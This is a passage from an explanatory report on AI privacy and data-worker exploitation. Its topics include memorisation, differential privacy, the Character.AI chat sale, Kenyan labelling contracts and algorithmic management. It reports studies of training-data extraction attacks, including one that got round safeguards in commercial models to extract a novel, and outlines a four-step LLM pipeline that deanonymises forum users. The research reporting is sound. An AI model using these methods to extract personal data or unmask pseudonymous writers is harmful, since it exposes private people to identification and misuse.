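Survey evidence only partly fits Nissenbaum's theory. Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users which data flows they found appropriate. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) reports that the answers depended mainly on whether the user had consented and whether the data was anonymous. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made little difference, although Nissenbaum's theory suggests it should matter a good deal.

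### The breach that hurts nobody

A hospital clerk might read a neighbour's file out of curiosity, tell nobody and soon forget it. The neighbour never finds out and suffers no distress or loss of money or reputation. The clerk has still harmed the neighbour if control over private information is an interest in itself, but if that control matters only for its consequences, the clerk has merely created a risk that led to no harm.

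The EU's Court of Justice tends to base compensation for data protection violations on their consequences. In *UI v Österreichische Post* (2023), the Austrian postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and a man who was upset to learn that it had linked him to a particular party sought €1,000. The court held that a claimant must show an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. But it refused to set a minimum level of seriousness for the damage, so a small amount of real distress can be enough.

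Later judgments addressed whether fear of misuse counts as damage. After hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court ruled in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that such fear can itself be damage. In *BL v MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop had briefly handed a customer's documents to a stranger, who apparently never read them. The court ruled that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not count.

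The hospital's neighbour would therefore get no compensation while unaware of what happened, though a regulator could still fine the hospital. This rule is sensible for compensation, since courts can't easily put a price on something nobody noticed. But it is an odd way to measure harm, because victims have no claim until someone tells them. Breaches of data rules are also not usually trivial. Unlawful use of nationality data, for example, was part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

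### What AI changed in recorded incidents

In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a public database of 1,049 AI incidents and controversies to study how AI affects older privacy problems. They read all 364 cases with a privacy label and kept the 310 in which a deployed AI product had put users' privacy at risk. A random sample of 69 unlabelled cases added another 11. For each of the 321 incidents, they judged whether AI had created the privacy risk, worsened it or made no real difference.

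AI had created or worsened a risk in 298 incidents, or 92.8%. The share varied widely across the twelve types of risk, eight of which are shown here. One incident can appear in several rows.

| Privacy risk | What it involves | Incidents | AI created or worsened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Disturbing someone's solitude, often with cameras | 160 | 154 |
| Surveillance | Watching or recording what people do | 150 | 134 |
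| Exclusion | Giving people no notice or control | 149 | 73 |
| Identification | Linking data to a particular person | 124 | 124 |
| Aggregation | Combining data to infer something new | 49 | 49 |
| Disclosure | Revealing or sharing data improperly | 45 | 28 |
| Secondary use | Using data for a different purpose | 39 | 33 |
| Insecurity | Guarding data carelessly | 17 | 5 |

AI made the most difference where it did things that people could not do at the same scale, such as recognising faces in a stadium or monitoring every employee through a webcam. It made the least difference where companies were careless. In 12 of the 17 insecurity cases, a company had guarded its data badly, as companies did before AI.

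The 92.8% figure covers only reported incidents that involve AI or other algorithms, so it does not show that AI causes most invasions of privacy. It also depends on Lee and colleagues' judgment of what would have happened without AI. Their data ends in August 2023, so it includes many incidents involving cameras and few involving chatbots. The experiments on language models are mostly newer.

### Collecting and memorising training data

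Developers train language models on text copied from a large part of the web, which includes personal data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a widely used training dataset that its makers had already filtered. Image datasets also contain personal data. One artist found private medical photographs of herself in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train image generators, and suspected that someone had stolen them from her late doctor's files.

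A model can then memorise some of this data. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and software adjusts it to make the correct token more likely. If the same phone number follows "call Maria on" on many pages, the model can learn to produce that number almost every time after those words. Larger models memorise more, and text is more likely to be memorised if it is repeated more often in the training data.

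Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first extracted people's contact details from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in work published in 2021. Two years later, researchers got ChatGPT to output training text by giving it simple, repetitive prompts. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) tested extraction more systematically. It gave seven small open models the 200 tokens that came before real personal details in web passages, and the models had to reproduce each detail exactly.

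Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model, completed 388 of 3,000 phone numbers (13%) and 329 of 4,695 email addresses (7%). GPT-J 6B, an older model whose training data certainly included the source collection, completed 495 phone numbers and 726 email addresses. Translating the prompts did not always stop the leaks. With Italian prompts, Llama 3.2 3B still revealed 91% as many Twitter handles as it did with English ones. Rewording the prompts in English worked much better, cutting leaks of handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of their original number.

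That last result suggests the practical danger is limited, because anyone who has the exact 200 tokens before a phone number probably already has the page that contains the number. The experiment is better evidence that models store personal data than that strangers can easily extract it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that needs no such knowledge. Researchers gave GPT-J 5,000 blank email headers, and its replies contained on average 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. The paper warns that models also invent plausible addresses, so counting everything that looks like an address overstates the leak.

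These are small or old models without the safeguards of a commercial chatbot. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract novels instead of personal data from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get round safeguards in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two.

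The results for Harry Potter were unusually high. In most of their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues recovered no more than a tenth of the book. Similarly, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 open models and found that most models had not memorised most books. The extraction of novels shows that safeguards against leaking training data can fail, but it provides little evidence of how often a chatbot would reveal a private person's address, because a famous novel appears on the web many times and an address may appear only once.

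Removing data from a trained model is also difficult, which makes it hard to fulfil people's legal right to erasure. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, argues that an association between a person and a fact is personal data if the person is identifiable and others could reasonably retrieve the association from the model. On that view, a developer must find out which facts a model has learned about someone before removing them. Even then, removal may be incomplete. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact deleted in English usually survived in Spanish or Chinese.

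### Differential privacy

A developer can instead limit memorisation during training. The strongest known guarantee is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. The training method M includes random noise, so it could produce many different models from either dataset. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results:

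P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

One record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is epsilon. When ε is 0, the record makes no difference, and larger values allow a larger difference.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a developer used Maria's medical record. The odds are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, nothing in the finished model can multiply those odds by more than e^ε:

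- ε = 1: 2.72 × 1/99 = 0.027, a probability of about 2.7%
- ε = 8: 2,981 × 1/99 = 30.1, a probability of about 97%

With ε = 1 the attacker still knows almost nothing, but with ε = 8 the guarantee allows the attacker to be nearly certain. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating its ε has therefore promised very little. These are upper limits on what an attacker can learn, and actual attacks usually reveal much less, so a model with ε = 8 may protect Maria quite well even though the mathematics does not prove it.

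The noise added for differential privacy makes the model less accurate. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained from the start with ε = 2 under a slightly relaxed definition of differential privacy, and judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that accuracy also tends to fall most for rare cases and small groups, so better privacy can mean more bias.

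The differential privacy guarantee applies to each record, which may not contain all of a person's data. In VaultGemma, a record is a passage of 1,024 tokens, and the privacy loss limit is 2 per passage. If Maria's address appears in 50 passages, the combined limit can rise to 50 × 2 = 100, which is too high to give meaningful protection. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts about groups. If a model learns that smokers get more lung cancer, an insurer can use that to charge a smoker more, even if the training data never included that smoker. A developer can also meet the standard while training on data it had no right to collect and keeping the original files forever.

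### Inferring traits and identifying writers

Some newer threats to privacy don't depend on training data about the victim. In the 2023 case, the Austrian postal company had guessed a man's politics from other facts, and a language model can make such guesses about anybody.

Staufer and Morehouse built a tool that shows people what a model associates with their names, and tested it with 303 EU residents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced 11 of 50 traits with at least 60% accuracy, including gender, hair colour and languages. The model could have guessed some traits without having stored anything about the person. A first name usually reveals gender, a surname suggests a language and perhaps an eye colour, and a model that guesses "heterosexual" for everyone will usually be right. But people may still object to a correct guess about their sexuality, and 72% of the participants wanted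 control over what models generate about them.

False inferences can also do damage. Lee and colleagues describe how lenders and health insurers have chosen customers using software that supposedly detects deceit from a person's voice. A lender can then refuse an honest applicant a loan because the software, which has no sound way to detect deceit, labelled her deceitful.

Researchers have long been able to identify people from anonymous data. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. These methods needed data organised in tables, so people who wrote under a pseudonym were fairly safe unless someone spent hours reading their posts.

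Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models have removed that protection. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check the results. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and account names, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

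The team then built a system for searching large numbers of accounts:

1. A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. A search program finds the 100 accounts most similar to the target.
3. A model chooses the likeliest match, and a stronger one checks it.
4. The system answers only if the stated confidence is high enough.

Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts at a setting where 99% of its answers were correct. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

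Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates may be too high, because people who link their accounts in public probably take less care to hide their identity than a whistleblower would. They also tested the agent on a harder case, interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. People also become easier to identify as they post more under the same name. In a test that used only what people had written about films, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more films in both, at a setting where 90% of its answers were correct.

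False matches also matter, because an innocent person may suffer for what somebody else wrote. Suppose an employer searches 10,000 anonymous accounts for those run by its staff, and only 100 are. If the system correctly identifies 45 of these and wrongly matches 1% of the other 9,900, it produces 45 correct names and 99 false ones. A careful attacker can require higher confidence and accept fewer matches, but an angry employer may not take that precaution.

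Differential privacy does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker reads posts that are already public. Lermen and colleagues also doubt that AI companies can detect them reliably, since each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. Websites can make posts harder to copy in bulk, which would help most against searches of whole forums.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

People tell chatbots things they would not post anywhere. Character.AI let users talk to invented characters for weeks or months and stored every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. When the company went bankrupt in October 2026, those conversations became assets it could sell to pay its creditors.

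In November the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to reject the sale of Character.AI user data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their case. The sale covered chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to flagged users. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors, and the attorneys general described other chats as sexually explicit. The company's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the only publicly named bidder was created a day before the company picked it.

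Under Nissenbaum's theory, the objection to a sale is that it changes who receives the information and breaks the terms on which users shared it, which were that the company would not sell, even though the type of information and the people it concerns stay the same. There are also arguments for a sale. If the buyer runs the same service, the chats stay in the setting where people wrote them, and many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for months. Creditors, who may include people the company has harmed, also have a claim to its assets. American bankruptcy law lets a court approve a transfer that a privacy policy forbids, after hearing from an independent ombudsman for consumers' privacy.

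According to Bot Mutiny, the auction was due on 1 December 2026. Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, urged the court to change the auction's terms. One possible change would be to sell the service with adults' data but exclude under-18s' accounts and data. Even then, if the company relied on the age people gave when they registered, the buyer would get the chats of children who had claimed to be adults.

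Users can't easily bid for their own chats, though many would presumably pay to keep a stranger from reading what they told a pretend therapist. A sale may not cause them any harm that a court would recognise unless the new owner leaks or misuses the chats. Deleting the chats earlier would have been the simplest way for the company to protect users. According to Giella, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in 2025, yet it still had minors' chat histories to sell a year later.

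### Regulators' cases against AI developers

Europe's best-known case began in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT after a data breach. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante found that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had started training on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had explained its use of their data poorly to users and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

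On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court in Rome that heard OpenAI's appeal, annulled the decision. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024, and the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base 20 days later. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then. The court held instead that the case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision.

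PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, so the ruling did not clear the company. The Garante has taken its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), off its website, but only "temporarily", according to the notice that replaces it. The Garante had already sent Ireland its files on the breaches it considered ongoing. The one-stop shop spares companies from fighting the same case in many countries, but the ruling means that a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office.

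No other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators have had more success by putting pressure on companies. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause plans to train on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on the model's output. The Irish regulator also took X to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. The regulator opened a new inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. Italy's ban on the Chinese service DeepSeek was still in force in March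 2026.

Clearview AI built a face-recognition service from billions of photographs copied from websites, and it has also fought regulators over jurisdiction. Italy fined it €20 million. Britain fined it £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal overturned that fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator had no power over a company that served foreign police forces. In October 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on that point and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

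Courts have rarely addressed the central question of whether a developer may train on personal data without consent. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne did so in May 2025, when it refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent order against Meta. It took the preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest in training on public posts and had done enough to protect the people who wrote them.

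## Exploitation of workers

AI developers rely on data workers to draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs, rate chatbots' answers, and label descriptions of child abuse to train filters to block them. Campaigners say these workers are exploited, although most agreed to do the job and many would be poorer without it. Low pay alone doesn't show that workers are exploited, and philosophers disagree about what does.

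### What makes a deal exploitative

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and the victim often gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a trader who finds a thirsty hiker stranded in a desert and sells her one bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker would have died of thirst without the trader, so she is worse off only compared with a sale at a fair price. Whether underpaid data workers are worse off similarly depends on whether their situation is compared with not having the work or with being paid fairly for it.

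Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped the modern debate, defined the fair price as the one people would agree on in a competitive market where nobody lacked information or was under undue pressure. In such a market, other traders would undercut the man with the water. John Locke argued similarly in 1661 that a merchant could fairly charge the going rate for corn in a port close to famine, but could not fairly sell a £100 anchor for £5,000 because the buyer's ship was in distress. On this view, if every employer in a poor city pays $2 an hour, a company that pays $2 may not be exploiting anyone. Wertheimer accepted that such a wage might still be unjust for other reasons.

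Other philosophers think the wrong lies in power. Nicholas Vrousalis holds that an employer exploits a worker when it enriches itself by having her do what it wants because of its power over her. Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, classed this as a theory based on freedom rather than on respect or on who benefits. A well-paid worker could be exploited in this sense if she works unpaid overtime because her manager can dismiss her at will. Richard Arneson objects that a man who sells a sandwich to a hungry customer also profits from her weakness, but does nothing wrong unless the price is unfair.

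Structural accounts of exploitation look at the rules and conditions behind a transaction. Matt Zwolinski calls exploitation structural when unjust background conditions bring it about. Gabriel Wollner describes a company whose market position forces it to take unfair advantage of others to earn as much as it can. *Exploitation and Unjust Structures* (2025) criticises applied philosophers for defining exploitation one transaction at a time and ignoring this background. But profiting from an injustice isn't always exploitation. In Zwolinski's example, an arsonist burns down a woman's house, and a builder who charges her the normal price for a new one gains from the crime without taking advantage of her.

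### Low pay, danger and lost jobs

A worker can be poor without being exploited. For example, a bakery close to bankruptcy may pay its baker badly because it cannot afford more, without anyone getting rich at his expense. Exploitation can also occur without poverty, as when one rich man buys another's yacht for an unfairly low price.

Dangerous work is not always exploitative. A diver who repairs oil rigs may know the risks and earn a high wage for taking them. The danger is evidence of exploitation if the employer hides it, or saves money on protection because the workers can't afford to refuse the job.

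Losing a job to automation differs from being exploited, because an exploiter has to gain from dealing with the victim. A company that replaces a translator with a program saves her salary but no longer gains from employing her. She has suffered a setback, perhaps a severe one, without being exploited. The remedies can also conflict, because a higher wage helps an exploited worker but gives her employer another reason to automate.

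Exploitation and job loss overlap when workers train their own replacements. *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* (Yadav, 2026) describes resistance among Indian factory workers to head cameras that record them for this purpose. A seamstress's wage pays for an hour of sewing, but the recording of that hour may be useful to a robot maker for years. If she can't refuse the camera and gets no share of what the recording is worth, she has a complaint about exploitation whether or not a robot ever takes her job.

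### The Kenyan contract

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. Sama's workers read and labelled passages about child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that became part of ChatGPT. *TIME* magazine published the terms in January 2023. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, according to MobileSyrup, and the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

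Economists call the total gain from a deal its surplus. Suppose a labeller would have accepted $1.20 an hour, and ignore Sama's other costs for now:

- Gain to divide: $12.50 − $1.20 = $11.30
- Labeller's gain at $2 an hour: $2.00 − $1.20 = $0.80, or 7% of the total
- Labeller's gain at $1.32 an hour: $1.32 − $1.20 = $0.12, or 1% of the total

Sama replied that the $12.50 "covers all costs, like infrastructure expenses", and the salaries and benefits of labellers, quality analysts and team leaders. It told *TIME* that labellers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that it asked them to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift. Some workers put the number as high as 250. Sama has also called its pay a fair wage for the region.

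The workers' share depends on Sama's other costs. If these came to $9.70 an hour for each labeller, only $1.60 would be left to divide, and a labeller on $2 would get half of it. That seems a lot to spend on offices and supervision in Nairobi, but Sama has not published the figures. OpenAI presumably thought the labels were worth more than it paid for them, and counting that gain too would make the workers' share smaller.

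The split is a poor test of exploitation because it depends on how desperate the worker is. The table keeps the wage at $2 and again leaves out Sama's other costs.

| Lowest wage the labeller would accept | Gain to divide | Labeller's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | $10.70 | 2% |
| $1.20 | $11.30 | 7% |
| $0.50 | $12.00 | 13% |

The labeller with the worst alternatives appears to get the best deal. The desert hiker is an extreme case of the same problem. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gain from buying the water, so by this test she would be exploiting the trader.

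Workers' lack of alternatives better explains what is wrong. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* puts unemployment among young Kenyans as high as 67%. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, told the programme that companies "could pay whatever" and still find someone to take the job. This counts heavily against the companies on a structural account of exploitation, but less on Wertheimer's, because mass unemployment affects the whole market and no employer singled out a worker in special distress.

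OpenAI could surely have afforded to double a $2 hourly wage. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, so the raise would have added about $32,000 to the bill if OpenAI had paid for all of it. But people often defend low wages in poor countries by arguing that higher ones would lead to job losses, and Wako-Ojiwa also says that many companies move to a neighbouring country when Kenyans push for better protection.

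A harder argument for the defence is what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. OpenAI had no duty to hire anybody in Kenya, the argument goes, so hiring labellers on poor terms cannot be worse than not hiring them at all if they agreed to the work and gained from it, and nobody else suffered. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, because the material was so disturbing. *TIME* reported that most of the labellers then moved to lower-paid tasks and others lost their jobs. Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the claim, although they find it difficult to say exactly where it fails.

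It may not apply in this case, because it requires consent and a real gain. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan told CBS News that she thought Sama had hired her to translate, but she ended up reviewing pictures of dismembered bodies and drone attack victims. Someone misled about the job hasn't meaningfully consented to it, and Wertheimer's fair market excludes this kind of ignorance. A worker left with a lasting mental illness may also have lost more than she earned. Concealment and poor care are therefore stronger grounds for the charge of exploitation than the 7% split. Telling applicants what the job involves also costs almost nothing.

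It is less clear who exploited the workers. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood labellers could refuse any task and see a counsellor one-on-one. Workers told *TIME* that sessions were rare because of the demands on their time, and one said Sama had repeatedly refused requests for individual counselling. Benjamin Ferguson argues that an exploiter must gain unfairly and must either believe that the gain wrongs the other person or be negligent in not believing it. OpenAI knew what was in the text because it had sent it. If it never asked what the labellers earned or how they were coping, it could be negligent in Ferguson's sense. The Cairo Review of Global Affairs' *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) calls for multinational companies to be held accountable for data workers' wellbeing.

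### Injury, pay and contracts

Much of what the public knows about psychological injury comes from individual testimony. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography for eight hours a day in Kenya and then worked a second job writing sexual messages as the human behind a chatbot. He had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and lost all sexual response, which damaged his marriage.

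The largest body of medical evidence comes from a lawsuit in Kenya, where around 200 people are suing Sama and Meta over work that included moderating Facebook. In December 2024 their lawyers filed reports from a psychiatrist who had assessed 144 of them and diagnosed PTSD in every one. These people volunteered for assessment and have a financial interest in the result, so the figure is weak evidence of how many moderators fall ill. Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 content moderators and found moderate to severe distress in more than a quarter. Those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. This pattern is what one would expect if the material caused the distress, though a single survey can't prove that it did.

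People who label training data still have to handle disturbing material, even as models improve. Before a model can write an autopsy report, for instance, people have to sort and annotate thousands of examples, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025).

Data workers in rich countries can face bad conditions too. The Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

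The hourly rate also leaves out unpaid time. About a quarter of respondents spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% got paid when there were none. For someone on the median wage and hours, eight unpaid hours reduce real pay from $15 to $11.76 an hour. The sample is small and the union campaigns for these workers, so the exact percentages deserve caution. More than half of the workers given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents regularly got tasks they weren't properly trained for. Rushed workers make more labelling errors, and the model learns from those errors, so poor working conditions also make the finished system worse.

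Some contracts in Kenya last only a few days, according to CBS News. Workers there said that if they finished a six-month project in three months, they lost the other three months' pay. For finishing early, they were given a bottle of soda and two pieces of fried chicken. Sama denies that it pushed them to work faster than its clients required.

Remotasks, a website run by the American company Scale AI, paid people for each task. Ephantus Kanyugi said the site would close a worker's account the day before payday and cite a policy breach. Scale AI said it paid for all work that met its guidelines. In March 2024, as workers began to complain in public, the site shut down in Kenya and locked everyone out. Theories of domination explain what is wrong here better than theories of fair prices do, because even at $10 a task, workers would have depended on a company that could close their accounts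 without a hearing.

### Expert labelling, lawsuits and organising

As models improve, their developers need harder questions and better-informed corrections, so they recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers. Mercor, which used to recruit staff for technology companies, now finds experts to help AI companies develop more advanced models (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). In October 2025 Mercor said it was paying more than 30,000 experts a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average above $85 an hour. That averages about $50 a day each, or some 35 minutes of work. Presumably a few work long hours and many earn very little. Expert labellers are harder to exploit than unemployed young people in Nairobi, because most have other ways to earn a living, but they too depend on a company that can end a project suddenly.

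Developers also still use cheaper labour. For example, Susana Opazo, a data worker in Chile, films herself doing housework so that developers can train robots on the recordings.

Workers in the United States sued Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025, and its competitor Surge AI in May 2025. They alleged, among other things, that the companies had wrongly treated them as self-employed, a status that usually means no minimum wage, overtime pay or sick leave. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reported in October that Scale AI also faces an accusation of spying on the people who train AI for it.

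Data workers find it hard to organise because they often work alone and under contracts that forbid them to discuss the job. Kenya's Data Labelers Association is campaigning for better pay and mental health care and for an end to strict secrecy clauses. In Germany, staff at TikTok and at the outsourcing companies Majorel and Telus have set up works councils, which represent employees inside a company. Content moderators in Spain have held their first strikes. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, describes the launch of Data Workers United, a network meant to connect such groups across countries. More than 100 people joined its first online meeting in late November 2026. For now, its money comes from a philanthropic body in the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam.

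### How software manages workers

Many data workers have software for a boss. Asia's told him when to switch from one invented persona to another. This is algorithmic management, which is also common in delivery, driving and warehouse work. For a food courier it might work like this:

1. The app scores nearby couriers on distance, ratings and how often they accept jobs. It offers a delivery to the one with the highest score, who has a few seconds to answer.
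2. The courier's phone reports its position, and the software compares the length of the trip with a target.
3. The software recalculates the fee for each delivery from current demand and the number of couriers waiting. Two couriers may get different amounts for the same trip.
4. If a courier's score falls too low, or the software suspects fraud, it offers fewer jobs or closes the account.

These steps reinforce each other. A courier who turns down badly paid trips gets a lower score, then fewer offers, and learns to accept any trip. Targets can also rise without anyone deciding to raise them. If a warehouse sets each month's target at the previous month's median speed, half the staff start out below the target. When they speed up to keep their jobs, the median rises, and so does the next target.

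In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in most of Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers for alleged fraud. Companies often say that a person makes the final decision to dismiss someone.

### Studies of injury, pay and stress

The best-known dispute about injuries concerns Amazon. In December 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate committee reported that the company's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and described an internal Amazon study that linked injuries to the speed of work. Amazon rejected the report and said a later review had found the internal study to be flawed. The comparison with the industry average can't isolate the effect of software, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their robots, their goods and perhaps how carefully they record injuries.

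From December 2017 the American government required most lorry drivers to record their hours with electronic devices, because tired drivers had been falsifying paper logs. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) found that drivers then kept to the legal limits more often, but that accidents did not fall. The devices did nothing to reduce the pressure to deliver, and drivers at small companies committed more offences such as speeding, probably to make up the lost time.

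Reuben Binns and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced a new variable pricing system in 2023, the drivers' average earnings fell from more than £22 to just over £19 an hour, adjusted for inflation and before costs such as fuel. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Uber disputed the findings. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be representative, and a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. Such competition less easily explains the rise in Uber's share.

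Clara Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples from studies of electronic monitoring. Monitored workers reported slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10), and performed no better. Monitoring accounted for only about 1% of the variation in stress. However, some workers may be affected much more than the average, and many of the studies covered milder monitoring than a modern warehouse worker experiences.

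Other studies found benefits. In an experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, Bing Bai and colleagues (2022) told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their tasks, while others got theirs from a person. The first group thought the process fairer and worked faster, perhaps because a person might favour friends. Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2015) found that after 392 American restaurants installed software that detects theft by staff, losses from theft fell by 22% and revenue rose by about 7%. Keith Chen and colleagues (2019) estimated that Uber drivers gained more than twice as much from choosing their own hours as they would from a less flexible arrangement. American data workers value flexibility too, according to the Communications Workers of America. But a company could let people choose their hours without keeping its pay formula secret or closing accounts without a hearing, so flexibility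 doesn't justify those practices.

### The European directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive came into force on 1 December 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law (Crowell & Moring, *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms and Individuals Working for Them*, 2024). It applies to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website.

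The Platform Work Directive's main innovation is a presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee. The platform then has to prove otherwise, as Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* explains. This moves the burden of proof from the worker to the company, which holds all the records. Authorities can also start the process themselves.

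The rules on algorithmic management mostly protect self-employed people as well:

- Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and which factors count.
- They may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while people aren't working.
- A human must take any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons.
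- Workers can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must normally answer within two weeks.
- Platforms must check the effects of their systems on workers at least every two years. They may not use them to put undue pressure on employees.

The protection will vary by country. Earlier drafts listed specific signs of control, but the final directive lets each state define the conditions, according to *A window of opportunity at risk*, an analysis of Germany's plans. The same annotator could be an employee in one country and self-employed in a neighbouring one. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, described similar uncertainty among employers before the deadline. A directive also binds governments rather than private companies, so if a government is late in putting it into national law, a worker generally can't rely on it in a lawsuit against a private platform.

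The directive covers platform work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It could help someone in Spain who rates chatbot answers through a website, but not someone in Nairobi who labels data for a European developer. A traditional warehouse that uses software to set targets is not a platform, so most of its staff must rely on other laws.

Where the law does not presume that workers are employees, disputes over their status often go to court. In October 2026 the ride-hailing company Lyft agreed to pay $272.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified its Californian drivers as independent contractors, according to Law360's *Lyft To Pay $272.5M To Settle California Misclassification Suit*.

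### The global convention

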